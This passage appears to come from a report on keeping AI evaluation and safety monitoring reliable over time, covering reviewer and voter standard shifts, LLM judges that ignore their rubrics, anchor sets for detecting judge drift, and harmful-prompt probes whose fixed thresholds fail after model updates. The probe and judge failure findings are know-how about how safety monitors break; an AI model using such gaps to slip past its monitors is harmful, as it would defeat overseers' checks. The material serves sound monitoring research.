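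At the health company, such a shift could hide an improvement. Suppose the assistant makes 4 severe and 40 moderate errors per 10,000 conversations, and an update halves the severe errors to 2. If reviewers who now see fewer severe errors start rating one in twenty moderate errors as severe, they add 2 to the count, and the reported rate stays at 4. The company would conclude that the update had not reduced severe errors. Levari and colleagues similarly suggest that people in institutions that try to reduce social problems may fail to recognise their own success.

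They think some concepts should change with circumstances. When yellow bananas run out, a shopper should start to accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start to treat jaywalking as assault because assaults have become rare. A severity threshold that can take a product offline is more like the definition of assault.

The students had no written definition of blue, threatening or unethical, so these experiments tested only unwritten standards. A written definition leaves people less room to shift their standard. The targets in the experiments were also much more common than those a company would face. The rarest made up 4% to 6% of cases, compared with 0.04% for severe errors in the worked example.

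### Feedback can reverse the shift

Research on screening had long suggested the opposite. In a simulated baggage check that Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2007, people missed a considerably larger share of the guns and knives when the proportion of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tried to explain the contradiction.

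They recruited 60 people online to judge the purple and blue dots in two rounds, and analysed the results of 51. In one round, participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and in the other they did not. Half of the first 200 dots in each round were blue, but only 10% of the next 400. Without feedback, participants called more dots blue once blue dots were rare, as Levari's students had done. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue. They had become more conservative in the statistical sense, meaning that a dot had to be bluer before they called it blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed in either round, so the shift was in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

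In a second experiment, 48 people judged shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made them more conservative, but this time the order of the rounds mattered. People who began without feedback broadened their category when the target shape became rare, while those who had just finished the round with feedback kept the narrower standard they had learned there.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep rough track of how often they answer "yes". If that rate falls and nobody tells them why, they may suspect that they have become too reluctant to say "yes" and start saying it more often. People who get feedback see their mistakes. When targets are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so people try to avoid them by saying "yes" less often. As a result, participants missed even some of the clearest targets.

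Professional training may change part of this pattern. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Growns and Kukucka in which fingerprint examiners became more conservative with feedback but did not shift without it.

The direction of the shift at the health company could therefore depend on what feedback reviewers get, which the frozen definitions do not mention. Suppose reviewers pass possible severe cases to a senior clinician. If they never hear what the clinician decided, they may start to pass on milder cases as severe ones become rare. If the clinician sends back every case that was not severe, reviewers will learn about their false alarms but not about the severe cases they missed. They would probably become more reluctant to flag cases, and the reported rate could fall even though the assistant's behavior had not changed.

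Telling reviewers to apply the definition consistently therefore does not guarantee that they will. The company also has to decide in advance who gives them feedback and on which cases.

### The same idea, three weeks later

Judging a dot takes less than a second and no expertise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied slower and more complex judgements in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper by other scientists, and the researchers did not know that it would appear both times.

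The researchers were only moderately consistent when they rated the repeated idea a second time. Their two ratings of its overall quality had an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times and 0 that the first rating did not help predict the second. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could have been zero.

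Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of unreliability than of drift in one direction. Drift would have moved most ratings the same way, but the reported figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average rise. A researcher who gave the idea a 6 could easily have given it a 4 or an 8 three weeks later. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident the change was more than noise.

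The evidence for a general rise is also fragile, because the rise was statistically significant only under some methods of excluding outliers. In a separate group of 24 researchers who rated all seven ideas twice, the average change was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues used this group to check whether practice with the form pushed scores up, but the result also gives reason to doubt that researchers in general had become more generous.

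The researchers' priorities seem to have changed less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight the researchers gave to each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change between the two occasions. Agreement varied widely across the qualities, with a weighted kappa of 0.63 for whether an idea was socially and legally acceptable but 0.28 for whether it was clear. A company could therefore write down criteria and weights that accurately describe its reviewers in both April and November and still get different scores for the same case.

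Zhang and colleagues also tested how this affects an AI system tuned to human ratings. After the first round, they adjusted an automated evaluator to match the researchers' scores and used it to choose new ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100 per person. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44 points over the same period. When they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the 0.29 gain, which many studies would have reported as an improvement, became a loss of 0.156, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

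They conclude that the gain disappeared after the correction, but the interval includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29, so the study was too noisy to tell whether tuning helped. Some of the noise came from the correction, which relied on a single repeated idea per person. The two selections also shared almost three of their six ideas on average, which would have diluted any real improvement. Among the ideas that differed, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it, again indistinguishable from zero.

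An anchor set therefore has to be large enough to separate a real shift from ordinary inconsistency. If reviewers' repeat ratings varied as much as these researchers' did, a company would need about 300 repeat ratings to measure an average shift to within a quarter of a point.

### Criteria that people discover by grading

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the question and observed how people's answers changed. The main evidence against locking definitions early comes from Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift, in which people changed the questions.

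The nine participants built language-model products for a living. They checked a model's output on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model picked out up to three well-known people or other entities and described each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to do this with EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, has the user grade outputs as good or bad, and searches for automatic checks that match those grades.

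According to the paper, the same five of the nine participants both wanted new criteria and reinterpreted old ones. Another participant had trouble with the rule against hashtags. Some outputs repeated a tag such as "#Nike" from the tweet, while others wrote only "Nike", and the participant had not considered whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

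Shankar and colleagues describe this as a circle in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before they settled any criteria, and one of them found rules that were not in the model's instructions. Grading first did not settle the criteria, because participants kept refining them as they graded more outputs. The researchers doubt that a longer session would have solved this, since the criteria adapted to the particular outputs people saw. They compare this to how courts keep developing legal standards as new cases arrive. On this view, any update that changes the health assistant's answers could also expose gaps in the company's definitions.

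The study is too small and informal to settle how early a company can lock its rules. The participants were volunteers recruited through a Twitter post, and they had nothing at stake. Most of them started from criteria that a language model had suggested minutes earlier. A group of clinicians who spent weeks on a definition, with records of past errors to consult, would probably leave fewer gaps. The researchers also did not check whether the revised criteria lasted, or whether they worked better than the originals on new outputs.

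Some of the revisions could count as evidence for a freeze. Two participants began with a rule that every entity the model extracted had to be a proper noun. After they saw how often the outputs broke the rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. The original rule may have been needlessly strict, or the participants may have relaxed it until the model could meet it, which a freeze should prevent. An observer cannot tell which happened from the change alone.

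Sticking to a standard also caused a problem. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad. A reviewer who did this under a frozen definition would produce consistent counts that no longer matched anyone's view of harm.

### Learning from the outputs or fitting them

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, which appeared at a conference in April 2026, examines whether such changes are drift or overfitting. Overfitting here means fitting a standard so closely to the examples at hand that it works less well on others. The researchers asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten ordinary users of such services to write criteria for AI answers to three requests in their field. Participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then read three answers and revised or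 added to their list. Five language models did the same task.

Some of the added criteria look like learning. The experts and ordinary users often added a criterion because an answer had left something out or got something wrong. One dietitian, for example, added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them for weight loss. A company would want its definitions to include such points, which the experts had not written down beforehand.

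Other additions may owe more to the particular answers the reviewers read. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. One dietitian read an answer that opened with a verdict on whether a cereal suited the user, then added a rule that answers should open this way. The experts, ordinary users and models all began to favour features they had just seen, such as clear layout and a supportive tone. The researchers connect this to work on how people update their beliefs, which suggests that people who see the same evidence tend to change their views in the same direction. Agreement among reviewers who have read the same answers is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right standard.

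The language models were more prone to this than the people. They tended to turn what an answer already contained into criteria and did not add criteria for missing or mistaken content. After reading answers about an algebra problem, one model required a breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first hint so that the student could continue. A company that let such a model revise its definitions could easily keep overlooking omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the medical tests by Wu and colleagues. But the models dated from 2024 or earlier and worked from a single simple prompt, so current models may do better.

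The study does not show how much of the change was learning, because the participants did not apply their revised criteria to new answers. If the revisions helped people find real problems in new answers, that would be evidence of learning rather than overfitting to the original three answers.

### Grading before the freeze

A trial period of grading before the freeze would address part of the problem that Shankar and colleagues found. One participant who had written criteria before grading suggested that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, but 20 would usually be too few. A kind of failure that occurs in 1% of outputs has an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 20, a 63% chance in 100 and a 95% chance in 300. One that occurs in 0.1% of outputs has only about a 25% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

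The company could limit overfitting by testing the revised definitions on a second batch of conversations, from different users and, if possible, a different version of the assistant. This would keep reviewers from fitting the standard to the typical behavior of one version.

The trial would also help with the shifts that Levari and Lyu found, because it would give the company cases whose labels reviewers have already debated and settled. The company would need these cases because the trial can itself cause a shift. Reviewers have to practise on many severe cases to learn the definition, and then move to live conversations in which such cases are rare. Levari's students broadened their standards after the same change from common to rare cases.

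Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing cases with known answers into professionals' ordinary work and giving immediate feedback on them. This adds to the workload, and at the time of their paper, researchers did not know how well feedback on only some cases would keep a standard from shifting. Even if the feedback did not, the inserted cases would serve as an anchor set.

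## Measurements of AI evaluations in which one part was held fixed

In laboratory studies, researchers could keep the cases fixed and see how people's answers changed. In a working AI evaluation, the model, the judges and the users' questions usually change together, so a change in score is hard to trace to one cause. Three studies from 2026 avoid this problem by each holding one part fixed: a set of chatbots, a set of human labels, or a detector's numerical threshold.

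### Unchanged chatbots, harsher votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad, and then learns which models wrote them. Many of the models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor had promised not to alter or models with published weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied the 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were fixed.

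They compared each vote only with other votes on the same pair of models, so the arrival of better models on the site could not distort the comparison. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all 14 pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

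A rise of that size could easily push results past a frozen action threshold. Suppose the health company asks users whether each answer was acceptable and has promised a review if 25% say no. If 17% say no at launch and users' standards rise as fast as those on Arena, an unchanged assistant will trigger the review in under five months.

The voters' preferences between models were much more stable. In Chen and colleagues' simple model of a vote, each voter has a minimum acceptable quality, rejects both answers if neither reaches it, and otherwise picks the better one. If two answers are worth 60 and 50, a voter with a minimum of 55 chooses the first and a voter with a minimum of 65 rejects both, even though they agree that the first is better.

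The 2024 data are consistent with this. From January to August, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the whole period), while rejections on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. If voters had simply become careless, the weaker model should have started to win more often. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell for several months, but the site then had few votes and a small set of early models.

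A company that wants to know whether its new version is better than the old one can therefore ask reviewers to compare the two, and a change in the reviewers' standards will have little effect on the result. Comparisons aren't enough for the pause rule, because it depends on whether a case is severe, and one case can be worse than another without being severe.

### Did the voters change?

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the rejections rose because people asked harder questions, vendors ran the same models with different settings, or the website changed. The site's operators had used a language model to tag every prompt for difficulty under a single set of criteria. With those tags and other features of the conversation held constant, the rise was still 1.57 points a month, and for easy English prompts without follow-up questions it was 1.30. Among models whose answers stayed about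 the same length, and whose settings were therefore less likely to have changed, it was 1.16. Within the periods between changes to the voting page, it ranged from 1.03 to 2.61, depending on how finely the researchers divided the periods.

The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size. The public log also contains no prompt text, so the tags may have missed some way the questions became harder.

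The people voting might have changed too, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues examined 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within the same identifier, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. In the narrowest comparison, which used only cases where the same identifier had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month. That comparison had only 11,642 votes, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6.

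These results suggest that individual people became harder to please, but the identifiers come from network addresses, which everyone in an office or university may share. If harsher people began to vote from an address already in the log, the votes under that identifier would become harsher even though nobody had changed their standard.

Newcomers were also harsher. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. A company could not restore last year's standard just by hiring new reviewers, because they may have spent the year using better chatbots.

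Arena's models improved enough that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Chen and colleagues think this is because people judge a chatbot against what they have come to expect from chatbots in general. Levari's finding that people widen a category when examples become rare would predict something similar. The Arena data cannot separate these explanations because model quality rose almost linearly over time. The data are evidence against a short-lived contrast effect, since voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair.

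### Subtracting the shared change

Verdicts on all the fixed models became harsher at about the same time, so each model could serve as a check on the others. Suppose the rejection rate for pairs that include model A rises from 15% in January to 23% in June, while the rate for pairs without model A rises by 7 points. Subtracting the 7 points leaves 1 point that might be due to A itself.

Chen and colleagues did this for the eighteen fixed models with the most votes over at least four months. Before the correction, seventeen appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19. The correction removed most of the false trend, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

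The subtraction removes whatever the pairs have in common, including any general move towards harder questions. It can therefore help show that a model has not changed, though it does not show why the votes became harsher. Knowing that the model had not changed would be enough to stop the health company from rolling back a sound version. The company could keep its launch version, have it answer a sample of current questions out of users' sight, and mix those answers, unlabelled, with the ones its reviewers rate. If severe ratings rose equally for both versions, the current version would probably not be the cause.

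The comparison requires reviewing more answers when failures are rare. At 4 severe cases per 10,000 conversations, the company would need to review about as many answers from the launch version as from the current one, or chance would hide the difference. Chen and colleagues also warn against correcting for every shift. If users' needs have really grown, a company should know that its users are less satisfied, so the paper recommends publishing both the raw and the corrected figures.

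### Reversing a written criterion

Arena's voters could mark both answers as bad, but they had no written standard and decided for themselves what "bad" meant. The study is strong evidence that verdicts can change even when the models are held fixed, but the verdicts of reviewers with a detailed definition might have drifted less.

A definition can only help if the judge uses it, and the judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* usually kept its verdict even when the researchers reversed the criterion. In most of these cases, it ruled that the answer violated both the original criterion and its opposite. This happened in 82.4% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 64.7% of those with LLaMA's. Some of those verdicts may have been correct. If the original criterion is that an answer should tell the user to call an ambulance, and the reversed one is that it should tell the user not to, an answer that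 never mentions ambulances violates both.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of cases, did the reverse in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% right and 25% backwards, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance. The poor result may be partly due to the model that wrote the answers.

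The judge in both experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and a current frontier model might not do as badly. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on research and coding tasks and still found substantial noise when they checked detailed criteria. Weaker models were also highly sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts consistently helped, though each extra verdict added less.

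The numbers assigned to the levels can also affect a judge's grades. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a grading scale but kept the description of each level. A judge that followed the descriptions would have matched each answer to the same description as before, apart from ordinary variation between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the renumbering affected every judge to some degree. If the health company reversed its severity scale so that level 1 meant death, the definitions would keep their meaning, but the weekly count might still change.

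Judgements can therefore vary even when the text of a definition is fixed. A company has to test whether its judge applies the text, and an easy way is to give it pairs of cases that differ only in the point the definition is about. The judge should pass one case in each pair and fail the other.

### Cases that only the judge can move

A judge that follows the definition at launch can stop doing so after an update. Li's study, which the opening section used to show how far a judge's scores can move, also offers a way to tell a changed judge from a changed product. It relies on an anchor set and works as follows:

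1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases. The team keeps these cases out of the rest of the monitoring.
2. The judge scores them all, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.
3. Once monitoring is under way, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth live case.
4. A program compares the new gaps with the original average and raises an alarm if they have moved too far in either direction.

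Suppose the health company's judge initially scores the anchors 0.10 higher than clinicians do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant gets worse, the live scores fall but the gap on the anchors stays at 0.10, because the anchors are old conversations. If the gap falls to −0.05, the judge has become stricter. The clinicians' labels could be wrong or out of date, but they can't cause a sudden change in the gap because they haven't changed.

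To decide when the gap has moved too far, Li uses a method based on betting. For each criterion, the program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each rescored anchor multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where g₀ is the original average gap, g is the new gap (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and λ is the size of the bet, which the program chooses using earlier results only. A parallel bet covers the possibility that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so an alarm at 100 gives an unchanged judge at most a 10% chance of ever causing a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

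According to Li, the usual alternative is to compare the latest batch of scores with the baseline after every new score, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate each time. When nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries. The rates are high because the test is repeated so often. Even 27 independent tests would have a 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75% chance of at least one false alarm, and Li's streams had room for up to 240 tests, although these overlapped and so were not independent. The betting method gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 streams.

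### Assigning the alarm

The company now has two alarms, one for falling scores on live conversations and one for the anchors. Under Li's rule, the company attributes the problem to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or if it goes off within a set number of cases (the guard window) after the live alarm. If the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of the window, the company attributes the problem to the product. The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores and may set off the live alarm first.

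Li tested detection using the version change described in the opening section, which made the judge slightly more lenient. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 cases, and the change came after the first 300.

| Anchors | Rescoring | Detected, assistant answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One every 20 cases | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | One every 8 cases | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
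| 200 | One every 5 cases | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

All 60 runs used the same version change with different random streams, so the perfect result shows that a large anchor set reliably catches that change, but not that it would catch others. The smallest anchor set almost always missed the change, which should worry any company that relies on a few dozen test cases to check its judge. Detection was also slow. With 200 anchors, the median delay for assistant answers was 498 cases, or about 100 rescored anchors.

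A lenient judge cannot set off an alarm for falling scores, so this version change did not test whether the rule attributes alarms correctly. Li used the stricter prompt to test that. With assistant answers and a guard window of 50 cases, the rule correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 91 of 120 runs. With a window of 300, it did so in 110 runs and attributed the alarm to the product in the other 10. With summaries and a window of 300, it was correct in all 120 runs, because the strict prompt lowered those scores further and the anchors reacted sooner.

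In half of these runs, the product got worse at the same time as the judge became stricter. The rule is designed to attribute the alarm to the judge in such cases, because a changed judge makes the live alarm untrustworthy. Li counts this as correct, and 53 of the 110 successes were runs of this kind. An alarm attributed to the judge therefore does not prove that the assistant is safe. The health company should keep its pause in place until it has restored the old judge or recalibrated the new one, and has rescored the recent conversations.

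The method also missed some real declines in the product. When only the product got worse, the method detected the decline and correctly attributed it to the product in 41 of 60 runs with assistant answers and 56 of 60 with summaries. Most of the other runs ended with no alarm.

*PromptOps* points out that a prompt revision that corrects a judge's known mistakes can make the judge worse on cases it used to handle well. A company that revises the prompt after an alarm should therefore have the judge rescore the whole anchor set.

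### What an anchor set can miss

Li's anchors measure shifts in average quality scores, while the health company's pause rule depends on a few severe cases in every 10,000. In the opening example, the judge triggered a pause by wrongly flagging 1.2 more harmless conversations per 10,000. A random sample of 200 ordinary conversations would contain, on average, 0.024 of these extra false flags. The company would have to fill its anchor set with severe and borderline cases, where a shift is likely to show up first. It could use that set to detect a shift in the judge, but not to estimate the error in the weekly rate, because borderline cases are much rarer in live traffic.

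A stable average can also hide a large change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes what happened when researchers replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge in an automated proposal reviewer, keeping the prompts and score threshold fixed. The new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. If that score were close to the old average, the average gap on an anchor set would barely change, and Li's alarm might not go off even though the judge had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

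Li's own figures include a mild form of this. Although the averages moved only slightly in the lenient version change, the two versions gave the same score to just 63% to 84% of items, depending on the criterion. A company should therefore also track how often the judge agrees with the human labels case by case, especially in severe cases.

Li also acknowledges that the anchor alarm is poor at detecting a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as drug doses, because the alarm pools all topics. Li adds that the human labels can become outdated when the standard changes, as when a medical guideline is revised, and people then have to relabel the anchors.

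### The same threshold on an updated model

A model update can change the result of a rule even when its numerical threshold, which looks like the easiest part to freeze, stays fixed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied detectors that flag harmful prompts. Each detector is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. It gives each prompt a score and flags those at or above a threshold. Shire and Kim set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated one without changing the detector or the threshold.

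In the worst of the 18 tests, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% before the update to 15.12% after it. Out of 100,000 harmless prompts, the number flagged rose from 1,010 to 15,120. Reviewing those flags at five minutes each would take 1,260 hours instead of 84.

The detector distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112.

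A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a detector flags any prompt that scores 6 or higher, five harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three harmful ones score 7, 8 and 9. The detector makes no mistakes. An update then raises every score by 3, so the harmless prompts score 4 to 8 and the harmful ones 10 to 12. The ranking is still perfect because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but the detector now flags three of the five harmless prompts. If the update had instead lowered every score by 3, the harmful prompts would score 4, 5 and 6, and the detector would miss two of them.

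A moderate shift in scores can greatly raise the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags the top 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations puts about 15% of harmless prompts over that threshold. Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim registered their prediction in advance for a set of 63 measurements. The shift and the spread together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the shift alone.

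### How common is the problem?

Across the 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10, fell by at least half in 1, and changed less in the other 7. These figures probably overstate the risk for a company making routine updates. The worst case came from replacing a raw language model, Mistral 7B, with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions, and few companies would make such a large change to a product already in use. Four tests are closer to ordinary practice because they replaced one release of an instruction-following model with the next.

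| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.25 times | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3% to 69.7% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 times | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

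The Mistral update is more dangerous than the one that flooded reviewers with false alarms. The detector raises far fewer flags, which looks like an improvement, but it misses 635 of every 1,000 harmful prompts, up from 262. A company that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed. Shire and Kim applied published AUROC-based criteria for deciding whether such a detector has gone stale, and none of the 18 tests indicated that it had.

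Updates meant to make a model safer can disturb the detector more than general updates. Shire and Kim trained copies of one model on different collections of examples. After 25 steps, the highest false-positive rate at any layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with examples about safety. Companies may therefore most need to check their detectors after safety updates.

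These models are all small and openly available, and the researchers built the detectors themselves, so the results do not estimate how often commercial detectors fail. A separate judge that reads only the conversation text would be unaffected by changes to the assistant's internal activations, but it would have a similar problem when its own model changed, as the Mistral-Small replacement showed.

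### Freezing the rate instead of the number

A fixed threshold can therefore change in meaning when the model is updated, so Shire and Kim reset it. They ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold so that the detector again flagged 1% of them, which required no newly labeled prompts. In all nine tests in the first half of their study, this brought the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

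The health company's frozen rule should allow the detector to flag 1% of a named set of stored prompts, and the threshold should come from a calculation that the company also fixes in advance. Managers would have no more freedom than before, because neither the prompts nor the calculation depends on this week's count.

After the worst update, the detector with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update, and on another dataset the share it caught fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. A company can set a threshold that keeps either the false-positive rate or the share of harmful prompts caught steady, but after some updates no threshold will do both. The company has to decide beforehand which matters more, and it needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how the other changes.

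The company must also not use live traffic in place of the stored prompts. Shire and Kim tried setting the updated model's threshold at the old threshold's rank among live prompts, which keeps the share of flagged traffic about the same. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the detector caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts in the seven model updates tested on one dataset, because the threshold had risen too. At the health company, a severity threshold that adjusted to each week's conversations would fail in the same way, letting more errors through as the assistant got worse.

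## Clinical trials and disease surveillance as tests of fixed definitions

Clinical trials and disease outbreaks both show the effects of having to fix definitions early. Researchers have to commit to a measure of success before they see a trial's results, and officials have to define a disease before they understand it.

### Naming the main outcome first

A trial of a heart drug can count deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays, and can also measure blood pressure or artery width, each at several dates. A team that chose among these measures after seeing the results could easily make a useless drug look effective, which is an example of the forking-paths problem. Investigators therefore name a primary outcome, or a very small number of them, before the trial begins. They judge the treatment by that choice and treat all other outcomes as secondary. A public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov,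 created under a 1997 US law, keeps a dated copy of the choice so that outsiders can compare it with the published report.

Van den Akker and colleagues found no fall in positive results among preregistered psychology studies, but Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a very large fall among registered heart disease trials. Their paper, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large trials of drugs and dietary supplements published before 2000 with later ones. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all 55 trials since 1970. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

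| | Before 2000 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Fewer deaths from any cause | 5 | 1 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. But in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome were not among those 12, investigators free to choose which outcome to report could have reported a benefit in 14 of 25 trials, or 56%. The closeness of this figure to the earlier 57% is the best evidence in the paper that naming the primary outcome in advance mattered.

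Registration and date coincide perfectly in this comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a few candidates. Later trials were not more likely to test treatments against stronger alternatives, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. Two other changes are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute helped to run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

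Their tables show that the later trials faced a harder test. By a rough sort of the listed outcomes, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a measure such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with only 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. This difference cannot explain the whole fall in benefits, because among the trials that counted deaths or events, the number that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

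The other doubt is whether the later trials registered early enough. Twelve of the 25 received their first funding before the 1997 law, so those teams probably registered partway through. Registration committed them to a choice before publication, but perhaps not before they enrolled their first patient.

Deaths could in principle settle whether positive results fell because trials had to name their outcomes in advance or because treatments had become less effective, since researchers can't choose a more favorable definition of death. If treatments had simply become less effective, fewer trials would also have found a reduction in deaths. The number that did fell from 5 of 30 to 1 of 25, but this could easily be chance, and 11 of the earlier trials either did not report deaths or were too small to detect a difference. Naming outcomes in advance probably explains part of the fall in positive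 results, but the data do not show how much.

### Outcomes that changed without notice

A trial register restrains investigators only if someone compares it with what they publish. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for a protocol or register entry from before each trial began and checked every outcome in it against the published report.

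Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies in their reports. Investigators had named 97 primary outcomes, and the reports presented 76% of them correctly as primary. Of the 818 secondary outcomes they had named, 45% were missing from the reports. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that were not identified as new.

Goldacre and colleagues did not count a changed outcome as an error if the report declared it. They followed CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials, which allows investigators to change outcomes if they declare and explain the changes. The 58 trials therefore all had undeclared changes, whether deliberate or careless. The team followed the same rule in its own work, declaring two outcomes that it added late in the project.

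The project did not measure how often the changes made a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues instead cite a 2015 review, in which eight studies had examined this question and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Some of the discrepancies that Goldacre's team found may have been harmless.

The journals received a letter about each of the 58 trials and published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven of theirs online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

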